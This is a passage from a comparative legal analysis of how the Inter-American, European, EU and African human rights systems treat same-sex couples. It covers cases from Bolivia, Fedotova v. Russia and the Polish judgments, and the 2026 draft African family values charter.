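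Bolivia has accepted the opinion in stages. Article 63 of its Constitution refers to a woman and a man when it provides for both marriage and free unions, which are stable relationships with the same legal effects as marriage. But same-sex couples have been able to register free unions since 2020. The Plurinational Constitutional Court upheld this in 2023 and called on legislators to bring national law into line with international standards, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bolivia's First Same-Sex Marriage Is a Historic Step Forward* (2026).

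Fabiana Bánzer and Scarlett Rocha applied to marry in Bolivia in October 2022. After the registry obstructed their application, they brought two constitutional actions, which relied partly on OC-24/17, according to La República's *Bolivia registra su primer matrimonio civil homosexual* (2026). In March 2026 a constitutional chamber, a court below the Plurinational Constitutional Court, ordered the registry to recognise their union as a civil marriage. They married in Santa Cruz on 7 August 2026.

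The order covers only this couple, and the Plurinational Constitutional Court must still review it. Until that court rules, other couples can cite the case in argument but cannot claim a right under it. If the court upholds the order, it will have to explain why a constitutional text that refers to a woman and a man does not exclude two women. If it reverses the order and leaves free unions in place, Bolivia will have the kind of separate institution that the Inter-American Court condemned in OC-24/17.

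### What separates the courts

One would expect a constitution that defines marriage as a heterosexual union to be the main obstacle. The decisions do not bear this out.

| State | Main decision on marriage since OC-24/17 | Man-and-woman rule in the constitution? | Result for the couples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Constitutional Chamber, August 2018, by majority | No, in the Family Code | Marriage from May 2020 |
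| Ecuador | Constitutional Court, June 2019, 5–4 | Yes | Marriage from 2019 |
| Chile | Constitutional Court, June 2020, 5–4 | No, in the Civil Code | Refusal, then a statute in 2021 |
| Peru | Constitutional Tribunal, November 2020, 4–3, and June 2022 | No, in the Civil Code | Refusal |
| Honduras | Supreme Court, January 2022 | Yes, with an express ban | Refusal |
| Panama | Supreme Court, February 2023 | No, in the Family Code | Refusal |
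| Bolivia | Constitutional chamber, March 2026 | Yes | Marriage for one couple, under review |
| Guatemala | Constitutional Court, July 2026, unanimous | No, in the Civil Code | Refusal, probably provisional |

Judges have ordered marriages in two of the three countries whose constitutions contain such a rule, while four of the five courts that faced no such rule decided against the couples. The Honduran constitution expressly prohibits what the others only leave out, so no judge could read it as complementary to OC-24/17.

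The rank of treaties explains somewhat more. Bolivia's Constitution, like Ecuador's, gives priority to human rights treaties that are more favourable, which gave judges grounds not to apply the definition of marriage. But Guatemala's Constitution also ranks human rights treaties above domestic law, and Lambda still did not obtain provisional relief. A high rank for the Convention helps judges who already accept the Inter-American Court's interpretation, but it does not oblige other judges to treat an advisory opinion as correct. Costa Rica was unusual in having settled that point more than twenty years earlier.

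The remaining explanation is politics, especially who sat on the courts. One judge changing sides would have reversed the result in Ecuador, in Chile and in Peru's first case. All nine of Ecuador's constitutional judges had taken office in February 2019, after a transitional body dismissed their predecessors. The previous bench, or the same bench with one different appointment, might well have ruled the other way. Eight states are too few to prove any explanation, but if constitutional texts had decided the matter, the votes probably would not have been so close.

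### How many states changed their law because of the opinion

Human Rights Watch lists nine Latin American countries with marriage equality nationwide: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay. An AP report published by América TeVé, *Piden declarar inconstitucional que en Guatemala el matrimonio sea solo…*, lists the same countries but adds that Mexico allows these marriages in all 32 states without a national law. Cuba is not a party to the American Convention. The other eight are among the twenty states that accept the Inter-American Court's contentious jurisdiction.

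Five of the eight countries had legalized same-sex marriage before the opinion, though Mexico had done so only in part. Its Supreme Court declared state bans unconstitutional in 2015 but left the state codes in force. Guanajuato, for example, did not begin marrying same-sex couples until December 2021. OC-24/17 may have helped in the states that held out, but their duty to allow same-sex marriage came from the Mexican ruling.

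Of the three later countries, Costa Rica and Ecuador acted because of the opinion, but Chile is a doubtful case. Its legislature opened marriage to same-sex couples in December 2021, a year and a half after the Constitutional Court's refusal. The government had introduced the bill in 2017, before the Inter-American Court adopted OC-24/17, having promised one in a 2016 settlement of a complaint to the Inter-American Commission. The regional system therefore influenced Chile mainly through that settlement.

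In a June 2026 open letter reported by La Estrella de Panamá, human rights groups cited OC-24/17 and said that over 70% of Latin Americans live in countries where same-sex couples can marry. Most of those people live in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and Argentina, where national courts or legislatures had acted before the opinion. Costa Rica and Ecuador together have roughly 23 million people, about a ninth of Brazil's population.

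## Same-sex couples before the European Court

Article 12 of the European Convention gives "men and women of marriageable age" the right to marry, in nearly the same words as Article 17(2) of the American Convention. The European Court has never interpreted Article 12 as obliging states to marry same-sex couples, but it requires states to give these couples some form of legal recognition under Article 8, which protects private and family life. The leading judgment, *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* (2023), also reviews the earlier cases.

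### From Austria to Italy

In *Schalk and Kopf v. Austria* (2010), two men complained that they could neither marry nor register their relationship. The Court accepted for the first time that a same-sex couple can have a "family life" under Article 8. It also said it would no longer treat the right to marry as limited in all circumstances to a man and a woman, partly because the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that right without mentioning men or women. But it left each state to decide whether to allow same-sex marriage, because the social and cultural meaning of marriage varies so much between societies.

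Austria had meanwhile introduced registered partnerships, in January 2010, so the remaining question was whether it should have done so sooner. The Court noted that most European states still had no such law, held that states could choose when to legislate, and found no violation. It did not decide whether a state that gave same-sex couples no legal recognition would violate the Convention.

In *Vallianatos v. Greece* (2013), the Court found that Greece had discriminated by creating civil unions for heterosexual couples only. The ruling required Greece only to open an existing institution to same-sex couples. *Oliari v. Italy* (2015) went further, holding that Article 8 required Italy to create a form of recognition for same-sex couples where it had none. The judges relied on the Italian Constitutional Court's call for legislation and noted that most Italians supported recognition. Three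 of the seven judges based their votes on these Italian circumstances and did not accept a general duty to recognise same-sex couples, so other governments could still argue that *Oliari* did not apply to them.

### Three Russian couples

Irina Fedotova and Irina Shipitko gave notice of marriage at a Moscow register office on 12 May 2009, and the office refused the same day. Two other couples were refused in St Petersburg in June 2013. Russia's Family Code defines marriage as a union between a man and a woman, and Russian law offered same-sex couples no alternative to marriage. One Moscow court added that the couple could not use the official form, because it had one field for "he" and one for "she". Same-sex partners also had no claim to maintenance after a separation, and could not refuse to testify against each other.

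A chamber of seven judges found a violation of Article 8 in 2021, and Russia had the case referred to the Grand Chamber, a panel of seventeen. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over its invasion of Ukraine. Russia remained answerable for events before 16 September 2022, when it stopped being a party to the Convention. On 17 January 2023, the Grand Chamber found against it by fourteen votes to three.

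### How the count affected the margin

The Grand Chamber first asked whether Article 8 imposes a positive obligation to recognise same-sex couples. It answered that its own case law already pointed to one, and that changes in national laws confirmed it. The numbers it had relied on over the years were these:

| Judgment | States recognising same-sex couples | The Court's description |
|---|---|---|
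| *Schalk and Kopf* (2010) | Fewer than half of 47 | An "emerging European consensus" |
| *Vallianatos* (2013) | 19 of 47 | A trend, but no consensus |
| *Oliari* (2015) | 24 of 47 | A "thin majority" |
| *Fedotova* (2023) | 30 of 47, counting Russia | A "clear ongoing trend" |

The Court then considered how much freedom states have in meeting the obligation. This freedom is called the margin of appreciation, and an amendment called Protocol 15 added it to the Convention's preamble in 2021. It depends partly on European consensus, and it usually narrows when an important part of someone's identity is at stake. Recognition of a couple concerns the partners' identity, and thirty states already provided it. The Court therefore held that states have very little room to refuse recognition altogether.

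States have more room to choose the form of legal recognition than to decide whether to grant it. Of the thirty states that recognised same-sex couples, eighteen had opened marriage to them and twelve offered only some kind of partnership, so the Court found no trend on form or content comparable to the trend towards recognition itself. The same survey therefore supports a strict rule if the judges ask about recognition in general, and a lenient one if they ask about marriage.

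A state may choose the form of recognition, but the protection it gives must be "adequate". The Court mentioned maintenance, tax, inheritance and mutual assistance, but did not list the rights that a partnership must include. Judge Darian Pavli, joined by Judge Iulia Motoc, agreed that Russia had violated Article 8 but thought this standard too weak. He wanted the Court to rule on discrimination too, and to make governments justify each benefit they withhold from same-sex couples. The Court declined, by thirteen votes to four, to examine discrimination separately, and so avoided saying how far a partnership may fall short of marriage.

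### Why Russian public opinion did not count

Russia offered three justifications. The first was protecting the traditional family. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim, but found that recognising same-sex couples does not harm heterosexual ones. The second was that minors need protection from the "promotion of homosexuality", an argument the Court had already rejected in a 2017 case about Russia's law against such promotion.

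Russia's third argument was that most Russians disapproved of same-sex relationships. The government said that if Italian public opinion had mattered in *Oliari*, Russian opinion should matter too. The Court replied that Italian opinion had not been decisive, and that a minority's rights would mean little if they depended on the majority's acceptance. Verfassungsblog's *No New Rights in Fedotova* (2023) calls the clear rejection of Russia's justifications the groundbreaking part of the judgment. This view is persuasive because *Oliari* had already established a duty but left governments with hostile electorates a possible defence.

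### The dissents

The vote was fourteen to three, but only Krzysztof Wojtyczek and Mikhail Lobov, the judges elected for Poland and Russia, disagreed on the substance. The third dissenter, Alena Poláčková, objected only to the panel's composition, because Lobov had stayed on after Russia left the Convention. The rules did not allow her to abstain, so she voted against every later point.

Wojtyczek's main objection, like Judge Vio Grossi's to OC-24/17, was that the judges had made new law instead of interpreting a treaty. He noted that European states have used at least six protocols to add rights to the Convention, and that Russia could not have foreseen a duty to recognise same-sex couples when it ratified the Convention in 1998.

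He also pointed out that the majority never said when this duty began. The Russian courts finished with Fedotova and Shipitko's case in January 2010, the month Austria's partnership law took effect, and in *Schalk and Kopf* the Court had not blamed Austria for waiting until then. One can reply that the violation continued for as long as Russian law stayed the same, at least until September 2022. That would support the finding against Russia, but it would still be unclear when the duty began.

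Lobov accused the majority of replacing consensus with the looser idea of a trend. Thirty states made up less than two-thirds of the total, and the other seventeen had nearly half of the population. He also thought it odd to defend pluralism within each country while imposing one approach on all of them.

### Does the right depend on its popularity?

Wojtyczek used the majority's reasoning about Russian public opinion against it. He asked why a minority's rights should depend on acceptance by most states if they must not depend on acceptance by most people in a country.

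Part of the answer is that Russia's majority was defending its own advantage, whereas the laws of thirty other countries are evidence from outside the dispute. Those laws also help to test a government's claims, because a state that predicts harm to traditional families should be able to point to such harm in countries that recognise same-sex couples.

But this does not explain the timing. Same-sex couples needed recognition as much in 2010 as in 2023, and the Court had already accepted in *Schalk and Kopf* that their need was comparable to that of heterosexual couples. The biggest change was in the number of states that recognised same-sex couples. Fedotova and Shipitko applied to the Court four weeks after *Schalk and Kopf*. They would probably have lost if the Court had decided their case promptly, so the delay of more than ten years seems to have helped them.

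The count of states does not always control the result, either. Lobov cited *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), in which the Court accepted Ireland's restrictions on abortion despite a European consensus against them. The popularity objection is therefore too strong if it means that the judges simply follow the majority of states, but the count does help determine when a right becomes enforceable and how far it extends. The Inter-American Court avoided this difficulty in OC-24/17 by refusing to let a lack of consensus restrict rights.

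### Why Article 12 still does not require marriage

The Grand Chamber could not have ordered Russia to allow same-sex marriage, because a single judge had dismissed the Article 12 complaints in a final decision in 2016. It still repeated that no article of the Convention has so far required states to allow it.

The reasoning comes from *Schalk and Kopf*. Article 12 grants the right to marry to "men and women", whereas most of the Convention's rights belong to "everyone", and it lets national law govern how the right is exercised. Since Article 12 did not oblige states to open marriage to same-sex couples, the Court refused to derive that duty from the more general articles on private life and discrimination. Vio Grossi's dissent made the same argument about the American Convention.

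The European position is open to an objection that Wojtyczek made from the conservative side. If same-sex and heterosexual couples have a similar need for recognition, every existing form of recognition should be open to both. He used this to question the duty of recognition, but it is equally an argument for opening marriage to same-sex couples, and the Inter-American Court used it that way.

The Court gives weight to what most member states do, so it may eventually require them to open marriage to same-sex couples. Andorra, Estonia, Greece and Liechtenstein have done so since the *Fedotova* survey, bringing the total to at least 22 of the 46 remaining members. The Court required Italy to give same-sex couples legal recognition when 24 of 47 states did. A similar majority for marriage would strengthen the case for changing the present rule, although the wording of Article 12 would remain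 an obstacle that does not arise under Article 8.

### Later judgments against Romania and Poland

Wojtyczek had also argued that *Fedotova* should not serve as a precedent, because Russia had stopped defending the case and nobody had presented the interests of states still in the system. The Court then applied it to two governments that did defend themselves, finding for 21 couples in *Buhuceanu and Others v. Romania* in May 2023 and for five couples in *Przybyszewska and Others v. Poland* that December.

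Two weeks after the Polish judgment, Prime Minister Donald Tusk announced a bill on same-sex unions, according to ILGA-Europe's *Joint statement welcoming European court judgement on Poland’s failure*. The statement concerns a further ruling, *Formela and Others v. Poland* (2024), on couples who had married abroad. The Court found a violation because Poland gave these couples no form of recognition. Poland could therefore comply by offering them a partnership, without registering their marriages.

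*Case of A.P. and R.P. v. Poland*, which a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on 2 July 2026, concerned a boy, R.P., born in London in 2014 to a Polish woman, A.P. His British birth certificate names A.P. as his mother and her partner, E.K., also a Polish woman, as his parent. The Polish consulate would not process his passport application without a Polish birth certificate, and the Polish registry refused to enter the British one in its records because it listed two women. The government accepted that he had been a Polish citizen since birth, but he could not obtain the documents to prove it.

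The Court found that Poland had violated the boy's right to respect for his private life and had discriminated against him. A legal tie to one's parents is part of one's identity, and the Polish authorities had hardly considered his interests. The Court awarded him €5,000. It found no violation of the family's right to family life, because they lived in Britain, had no concrete plans to move and had shown no actual obstacle to living together. A.P.'s claim about her own private life also failed.

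Judge Frédéric Krenc, in a partly dissenting opinion, called the reliance on residence circular. The family said they had considered returning to Poland after Brexit but that the refusal was an obstacle. Tryfonidou (2026), in *Cross-Border Recognition of Parenthood by Same-Sex Couples under the ECHR*, likewise argues that non-recognition can affect where a family is able to live. The objection is strong, but the family's lack of firm plans made the harm harder to prove. Krenc also found it odd that, in law, the boy could have a private life in Poland while his family had no family life there.

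The judgment leaves E.K.'s position uncertain. She was not an applicant, and the central finding concerns a certificate that names the child's birth mother. The Court criticised Poland for having no procedure to recognise a second parent of the same sex, but did not say that the registry must record E.K. as a parent. Polish courts and the interior ministry have since told officials to issue identity documents based on foreign certificates. That would solve the passport problem without making E.K. a legal parent.

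In a companion case, *A.D.-K. and Others v. Poland*, the birth mother was British and her partner was Polish. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash News* (2026), the Court declared the complaint inadmissible because the effects on the child did not seem serious enough. This reasoning is hard to accept, since a child whose only Polish parent is the non-biological mother has the most to gain from recognition of that tie.

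### The EU ruling on marriages from other member states

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is separate from the Strasbourg court and applies EU law to the Union's 27 members. In November 2025 it ruled in the case of two men, one a Polish national and the other a national of both Poland and Germany, who had married in Berlin in 2018. They were living in Germany and planned to move to Poland as a married couple, according to Law & Religion UK's *Inter-state recognition of same-sex marriage in EU law*. Polish officials had refused to enter their marriage in the civil register.

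The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Citizenship of the Union* (2025) announced that a member state must recognise a same-sex marriage between EU citizens who lawfully married in another member state while exercising their freedom to move and live there. States can choose the procedure, but Religion Clause's *European Union Court of Justice* (2025) quotes the judges objecting to the lack of a procedure equivalent to the one for heterosexual couples. Poland enters heterosexual marriages from abroad in its civil register, so it must do the same for same-sex marriages.

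This goes further than *Formela*. It also extends the Luxembourg court's own 2018 judgment in *Coman*, which required states to recognise a same-sex marriage only so that a spouse from outside the EU could obtain a right of residence.

Free movement law produced the stronger result because it addresses a different question. The Strasbourg court decides what minimum protection a state must create and lets the state choose its form. In the Luxembourg case, German law had already given the men the status of spouses, and the question was whether they could lose it by moving to Poland. Free movement law prohibits deterring people from moving, so the couple could succeed while still living in Germany, whereas A.P.'s family lost part of their case because they lived in Britain.

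The protection is also narrower. States must recognise the marriage "for the purpose of the exercise of the rights conferred by EU law", according to the court's press release, quoted in StopVAW's *European Union* (2025). The ruling does not oblige Poland to let same-sex couples marry. Two women who have always lived in Warsaw gain nothing from it and have to rely on Article 8 and the Polish legislature.

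Even the couples covered by the Luxembourg judgment face resistance in Poland. On 20 March 2026 the country's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment and held that refusing to register such marriages violates EU law, according to ILGA-Europe's *Poland*. PinkNews' *Poland’s top court overturns plan to recognise EU same-sex marriages* (2026) reports that on 28 July the Constitutional Tribunal announced a unanimous decision that registrars could not register them. The Tribunal's authority is in dispute, since the Strasbourg court held in 2021 that one of the Tribunal's panels was not a lawfully established court. Polish registrars face contradictory rulings from two of the country's highest courts, although under EU law the Luxembourg judgment prevails.

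## Sexual orientation and "positive African values" in the African system

Neither the African Court nor the African Commission has decided what the African Charter requires for same-sex couples. The dispute has instead been over the Charter's wording, which organisations may take part in the Commission's sessions and, most recently, a proposed charter on the family.

### What the Charter provides

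Article 2 of the Organization of African Unity's *African Charter on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (1981) entitles every individual to the Charter's rights "without distinction of any kind such as" race, sex or religion. The list ends with "other status", so it is open-ended. Article 3 guarantees equality before the law and equal protection of the law without listing any grounds.

The Charter contains no right to marry and no general right to privacy. A same-sex couple would therefore lack the provisions on private life that helped couples before the European and Inter-American courts, and would have to rely on equality, dignity and the article on the family. Their claim would be harder but not hopeless, because the Commission has found unwritten rights in the Charter before. In a 2001 decision on oil pollution in Nigeria's Ogoniland, it derived rights to housing and food from other articles.

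Article 18 of the African Charter describes the family as the natural unit of society and the custodian of the morals and traditional values the community recognises. Article 17 requires the state to promote and protect those morals and values. Neither article defines "family" or explains what a state should do when its communities hold different values. Article 18 also requires states to end every form of discrimination against women, so the Charter does not protect family tradition unconditionally.

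Articles 27 to 29 of the African Charter impose duties on individuals, which the European Convention does not. People must respect their parents, work for the cohesion of the family, and treat others without discrimination. Article 29(7) obliges them to preserve and strengthen "positive African cultural values" in a spirit of tolerance, dialogue and consultation.

The word "positive" implies that some African cultural values do not qualify, but the Charter does not define it. Article 61 provides the nearest thing to a test, letting the Commission take account of African practices if they are "consistent with international norms on human and people's rights". The preamble to the 2003 Maputo Protocol describes African values as based on equality, peace, freedom, dignity, justice, solidarity and democracy.

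Under Article 61, African practices count only when they are consistent with international norms, so they cannot justify something those norms prohibit. They can still guide the Commission on the many questions that international norms leave open. For instance, Article 29(1) makes it a duty for adults to support their ageing parents, but international norms do not settle how far that duty extends.

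### Duties as limits on rights or as moral guidance

On one reading, the Charter's duties limit its rights. A government could argue that two men who live together fail in their duty to preserve the family, and that the state may punish them for it. On the other reading, the duties are moral guidance. The Charter's procedures support this second reading. They allow complaints only against states, so no body can hear a claim that an individual has neglected his parents or African culture.

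The Commission's case law takes a middle course, based on Article 27(2), which requires people to exercise their rights "with due regard to the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest". In *Media Rights Agenda v. Nigeria* (1998), which concerned a military government's bans on newspapers, the Commission held that these are the only legitimate reasons for limiting Charter rights. A limitation must also be strictly proportionate to its benefits and must never make the right illusory. A government therefore cannot use the duties in Articles 28 and 29 as additional grounds for restriction, and must instead justify the restriction under Article 27(2) and meet the proportionality test.

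"Morality" is one of the permitted grounds for limiting rights, so a government could still invoke it against gay people. But *Legal Resources Foundation v. Zambia* (2001) makes it harder for a government to use public opinion to support that argument. Zambia had required presidential candidates to have two Zambian parents, and it argued that the public supported the rule. The Commission replied that popular will alone cannot justify limiting a right. The European Court later took a similar view of Russian public opinion in *Fedotova*.

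Governments sometimes win under Article 27(2). In *Prince v. South Africa* (2004), a Rastafarian could not become an attorney because he had convictions for possessing cannabis and intended to keep using it for religious reasons. The Commission accepted the general ban on cannabis as a reasonable limit on his religious freedom. The African Court applied Article 27(2) more strictly in *Mtikila v. Tanzania* (2013), where it rejected Tanzania's ban on independent election candidates.

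Neither body has applied the test to a law against same-sex conduct. Such a law would probably be hard to justify as proportionate, since it completely bans private acts between consenting adults. But the Commission has deferred to a blanket criminal ban before, in *Prince*.

### The Coalition of African Lesbians

Observer status with the Commission lets an NGO attend and speak at the Commission's public sessions, and an NGO needs it before it can go to the African Court. The Coalition of African Lesbians, a network of women's organisations based in South Africa, applied in 2008. The Commission refused in 2010, saying that the Coalition's activities did not promote or protect any right in the Charter.

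The Coalition applied again, and in April 2015 the Commission granted it observer status. That June the African Union's Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, asked the Commission to withdraw the status and to review its criteria for all NGOs. The Council wanted the Commission to take account of "fundamental African values, identity and good traditions" and to exclude NGOs that might try to impose contrary values.

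The Council made these demands when it considered the Commission's activity report. Under Article 59(3) of the Charter, the Commission can publish this report only after the Union's heads of state have considered it, which the Council does on their behalf. The Coalition and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights asked the African Court for an advisory opinion on whether "considering" a report includes telling the Commission what to decide. In September 2017 the Court declined to answer because the two organisations lacked standing, as the African Union had not recognised either of them.

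The Commission defended its decision and left the Coalition's observer status in place. In June 2018 the Executive Council gave the Commission until the end of the year to withdraw it. The Council added that the Commission's independence was merely functional and did not make it independent of the political bodies that had created it. The Commission withdrew the status that August.

No judge has ruled on whether the Council had the power to do this, and the Charter gives little support for such a power. Under Article 31, commissioners serve in their personal capacity, and under Article 45, the Commission is responsible for interpreting the Charter. If ministers could reverse the decisions in a report when they considered it, a government could use the same power to defend itself against a finding that it had tortured prisoners. The Council also referred to "African values" without the Charter's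 word "positive" or the test in Article 61.

In late 2022 the Commission refused observer status to three more organisations that work on the rights of LGBT people: Alternative Côte d'Ivoire, Human Rights First Rwanda and Synergía. It reasoned that the Charter does not expressly recognise sexual orientation as a right or freedom, and that sexual orientation is contrary to African values. The first reason is beside the point, because Article 2 protects people in the enjoyment of rights that everyone has, so the applicants did not need a separate right to a sexual orientation. The Charter does not mention albinism either, yet the Commission has repeatedly urged states to protect people with albinism from attack. In giving the second reason, the Commission assumed an answer to the disputed question of what African values are.

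### Resolution 275

In May 2014, a year before it admitted the Coalition, the Commission adopted Resolution 275 on violence and other abuses against people because of their real or imputed sexual orientation or gender identity. It condemns attacks by officials and by private persons, including murder, rape, arbitrary arrest and blackmail. It urges states to pass and apply laws against such violence, investigate it properly and prosecute those responsible. It also calls on states to let human rights defenders work without stigma, reprisals or prosecution, a request that is hard to reconcile with the Commission's refusals in 2022.

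What the resolution implies about discrimination is debatable. Abrusci, in *A Tale of Convergence*, a comparison of the regional systems, emphasises that it condemns violence without mentioning a prohibition of discrimination based on sexual orientation. This is right about what the Commission asks states to do, but in the preamble the Commission recalls Articles 2 and 3 and expresses alarm at discrimination as well as violence. It evidently thought equality was relevant, though it did not ask states to repeal laws against same-sex conduct.

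### What the system has decided about couples

The only complaint to the Commission that directly challenged such a law ended without a ruling. In 1994 William Courson challenged Zimbabwe's ban on sex between consenting men. The commissioner acting as rapporteur said that homosexuality "offends the African sense of dignity and morality" and was inconsistent with positive African values. Courson withdrew the complaint in 1995.

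In 2006, in a case about political violence in Zimbabwe, the Commission wrote that Article 2 aims at equal treatment irrespective of, among other things, sexual orientation. This statement is a better guide to the Charter than the rapporteur's earlier remark because it comes from the Commission's reasons in a decided case. But Abrusci goes too far in describing it as overruling the earlier stance, since the rapporteur's remark was never a decision and the 2006 statement did not affect the outcome of the case.

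International law also supports a reasonable argument that Article 2 of the Charter covers sexual orientation. Article 60 requires the Commission to draw inspiration from international human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, held in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) that the Covenant's ban on sex discrimination covers sexual orientation, and the Covenant's list of grounds closely resembles the one in Article 2. But the committee held in *Joslin v. New Zealand* (2002) that the Covenant does not oblige states to open marriage to same-sex couples. African judges who followed the committee would probably reject criminal punishment for same-sex conduct but not require states to allow same-sex marriage.

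So far they have done neither. No published decision of the Court or the Commission settles any of these points:

- whether a state may punish consensual sex between adults of the same sex
- whether it must recognise a same-sex couple in any form
- whether it must open marriage to same-sex couples or recognise their foreign marriages

The first of these seems the most likely to reach the Court. Consensual same-sex activity was illegal in 31 African countries in 2024, according to Amnesty International figures cited in Global Voices' *Fighting Western imports* (2026). Niger has since adopted a penal code that punishes it. Of the seven states that allow individuals to sue them in the African Court, all but Guinea-Bissau now have such laws. A person convicted in Malawi, for example, could bring a case after exhausting remedies there. South Africa has allowed same-sex couples to marry since 2006,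 but did so under its own constitution.

### Family law in Mali

In *APDF and IHRDA v. Mali* (2018), the African Court did rule on a conflict between treaty rights and family law based on religion and custom. Mali's parliament passed a family code in 2009 that gave women more equal rights. After mass protests led by Muslim organisations, the president sent it back, and parliament adopted a more conservative version in 2011. Two NGOs with observer status at the Commission, one Malian and one pan-African, challenged the 2011 code.

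The Court found that it violated the Maputo Protocol and other treaties in several ways:

- Girls could marry at 16, or at 15 with special permission, while men had to be 18. The Protocol sets a minimum age of 18 for women.
- Religious ministers could conduct marriages without a legal penalty if they failed to check that both parties consented.
- Religious or customary law governed inheritance unless the deceased had chosen otherwise. Under the Islamic rules in use, a woman often received half of a man's share, and children born outside marriage had no right to inherit.
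- By keeping these rules, Mali had failed in its duty to eliminate practices harmful to women and children.

Mali argued that the protests had left it no choice, and that people would obey a law only if it reflected social, cultural and religious realities. The Court did not accept these arguments as an excuse for breaching treaties Mali had ratified, and ordered it to amend the code.

The judgment undermines the claim that a state can defend a family law just by showing that it follows tradition. It is less useful to same-sex couples. The Maputo Protocol expressly sets a minimum age for marriage, and Mali had set a lower one. No African treaty mentions sexual orientation, so a court would have to interpret a treaty as imposing a duty to same-sex couples before it could place that duty above custom.

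### The draft charter of June 2026

Some politicians want to rule out that interpretation. African legislators and religious campaigners drafted an African Charter on Family, Sovereignty and Values at three conferences in Entebbe, Uganda, between 2023 and 2025. A fourth conference, which Ghana's parliament hosted in Accra from 3 to 6 June 2026, adopted it. A few days earlier, that parliament had passed a bill that would punish identifying as gay with up to three years in prison, according to Human Rights Watch's *External Actors Pressing ‘Family Values’ in Africa* (2026).

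The draft defines marriage as "the union between a man and a woman" and recognises people only as male or female, according to Christian Today's *Twenty African countries back charter affirming traditional marriage and opposition to abortion*. Article 4 tells governments to "identify and repeal" legal instruments that undermine the family, and its targets include abortion rights and the "LGBT agenda". Other articles deal with economic sovereignty. Africa Is a Country's *Between feminism and pan-Africanism* (2026) describes provisions to protect indigenous seeds and reduce African countries' debt and dependence on raw material exports.

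Article 5 of the draft addresses the central issue in the dispute about interpretation. According to Global Voices' summary, states should not endorse or implement foreign concepts of sexuality and gender rights that conflict with African values, or with Africa's understanding of human rights treaties "in their originally negotiated form". Judges Vio Grossi and Wojtyczek argued in their dissents that courts should not add new duties to old treaties. The draft would make a similar view a rule for the whole continent. It would be in tension with Article 60 of the African Charter, under which the Commission draws on a body of international law that keeps growing.

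Supporters say the draft would free African governments to make their own social policy. Christian Daily's *Why the proposed African Family Values Charter is dividing the continent* reports their argument that foreign governments, donors and international organisations have too much influence over family and education policy. Supporters also complain that negotiators give African delegations complex treaties and too little time to read them. Hilmelda Tenkeu, the Cameroonian feminist who wrote the article in Africa Is a Country, agrees with this complaint and with much of what the draft says on seeds, minerals and debt. But unfair negotiations are a reason to change how states negotiate, not evidence that marriage must exclude same-sex couples.

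Critics reply that the draft is partly foreign. Human Rights Watch names Family Watch International, from the United States, and Christian Council International, from Europe, as backers of the conferences. Family Watch International denies taking part in or sponsoring the Accra meeting and calls the draft "African-directed and controlled", according to Metro Weekly (2026). But it hosts a copy of the draft on its website. The draft's final article also cites inspiration from the Geneva Consensus Declaration, a US-led statement from 2020 that denies any international right to abortion. Foreign involvement would not make a treaty invalid, and African legislators can hold these views sincerely, but such involvement is awkward for a text that treats foreign origin as a reason to reject other people's norms.

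The legal objections matter more. Human Rights Watch argues that the draft conflicts with the African Charter, the Maputo Protocol and the African children's charter, three treaties that African states wrote themselves. The conflict is clearest on women's rights. *Why protecting African values must include women's rights*, an opinion article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, compares the draft with the Maputo Protocol, which guarantees contraceptive choice, family-planning education and, in some circumstances, abortion. The draft rejects references to sexual and reproductive rights and proposes that states review or withdraw from treaties that contradict it. The Initiative for Strategic Litigation in Africa, a legal organisation quoted in MambaOnline's *Explained*, concludes that the draft keeps the language of rights but "systematically empties that language of its protective content".

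The conflict is less certain for same-sex couples because it depends on an interpretation of Articles 2 and 3 that no African body has yet adopted in a binding decision. If a state signed the draft and refused to recognise a same-sex couple, the couple could not cite an African ruling that the state had defied.

### Who has endorsed the draft, and its status

Reports differ widely on how much support the draft had. Twenty countries endorsed it in Accra, while South Africa and Mozambique declined, according to allAfrica's *Ghana*. South Africa's delegation cited its Bill of Rights and its regional and international obligations. Mozambique cited logistical problems and the need to consult at home first, so C-Fam's *Ghana Emerges as Family Values Leader in Africa* is misleading when it counts Mozambique as an opponent. Ghana's parliament announced that the draft was adopted unanimously, which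 could be true only if the two abstentions are not counted.

The delegates were mostly members of parliament, who cannot commit their states to a treaty without formal authority, so Africa Is a Country is wrong to say that twenty governments adopted the draft. The organisers had not published a list of the endorsing countries by August.

By late September the claimed number had doubled to forty. Daily Trust's *40 African Countries Endorse Charter to Strengthen Families, Protect Children* (2026) attributes the figure to Segun Adebayo, the director of a policy centre that supports the draft, but does not name the countries. It also quotes him as saying that the text "is for African countries to endorse", which suggests that he was still hoping for official support. A 2025 version of the preamble, quoted in Keguro's *African Charter* (2026), already welcomed the charter's adoption by Africa's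 first ladies and by ministers of health, education and foreign affairs, also without naming any of them.

Supporters hope to bring the draft to the African Union's Assembly in February 2027. *Anti-rights Charter Faces 'Very Long Process' To Reach African Union* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Robert Eno, the African Court's registrar, said the Union did not propose the draft, had not received it and had not scheduled it for discussion. He added that it would have to go through a long process before reaching the Assembly. The Accra conference also asked a body of African parliamentary speakers to adopt its resolutions, but that body cannot make African Union law either.

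Even if the Assembly adopted the draft as a treaty, it would bind only the states that ratified it and would not automatically cancel their earlier commitments. Forty-six states have ratified the Maputo Protocol, and any of them that also joined the new treaty would be bound by both until it withdrew from one. Amending the African Charter would require the Commission's opinion and then the approval of a majority of the Charter's parties. For now the draft is a proposal from a conference that cannot make law, and it ranks below even a resolution of the Commission. A government could cite the draft as evidence of African values, but under Article 61 the government would still have to show that the practices in question are consistent with international human rights norms.

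## Changing one's legal gender

Legal gender recognition is the official change of a person's name and sex or gender marker in the civil register and on documents such as passports. Without it, a trans woman whose identity card describes her as male has to keep explaining herself to employers, border guards and hotel staff. The European and Inter-American courts both require states to offer recognition, but they disagree about the conditions a state may attach.

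| Condition | Inter-American Court | European Court |
|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation, or surgery that causes it | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | Not allowed | Allowed in 2017, now in some doubt |
| Medical examination | Not allowed | Allowed in 2017 |
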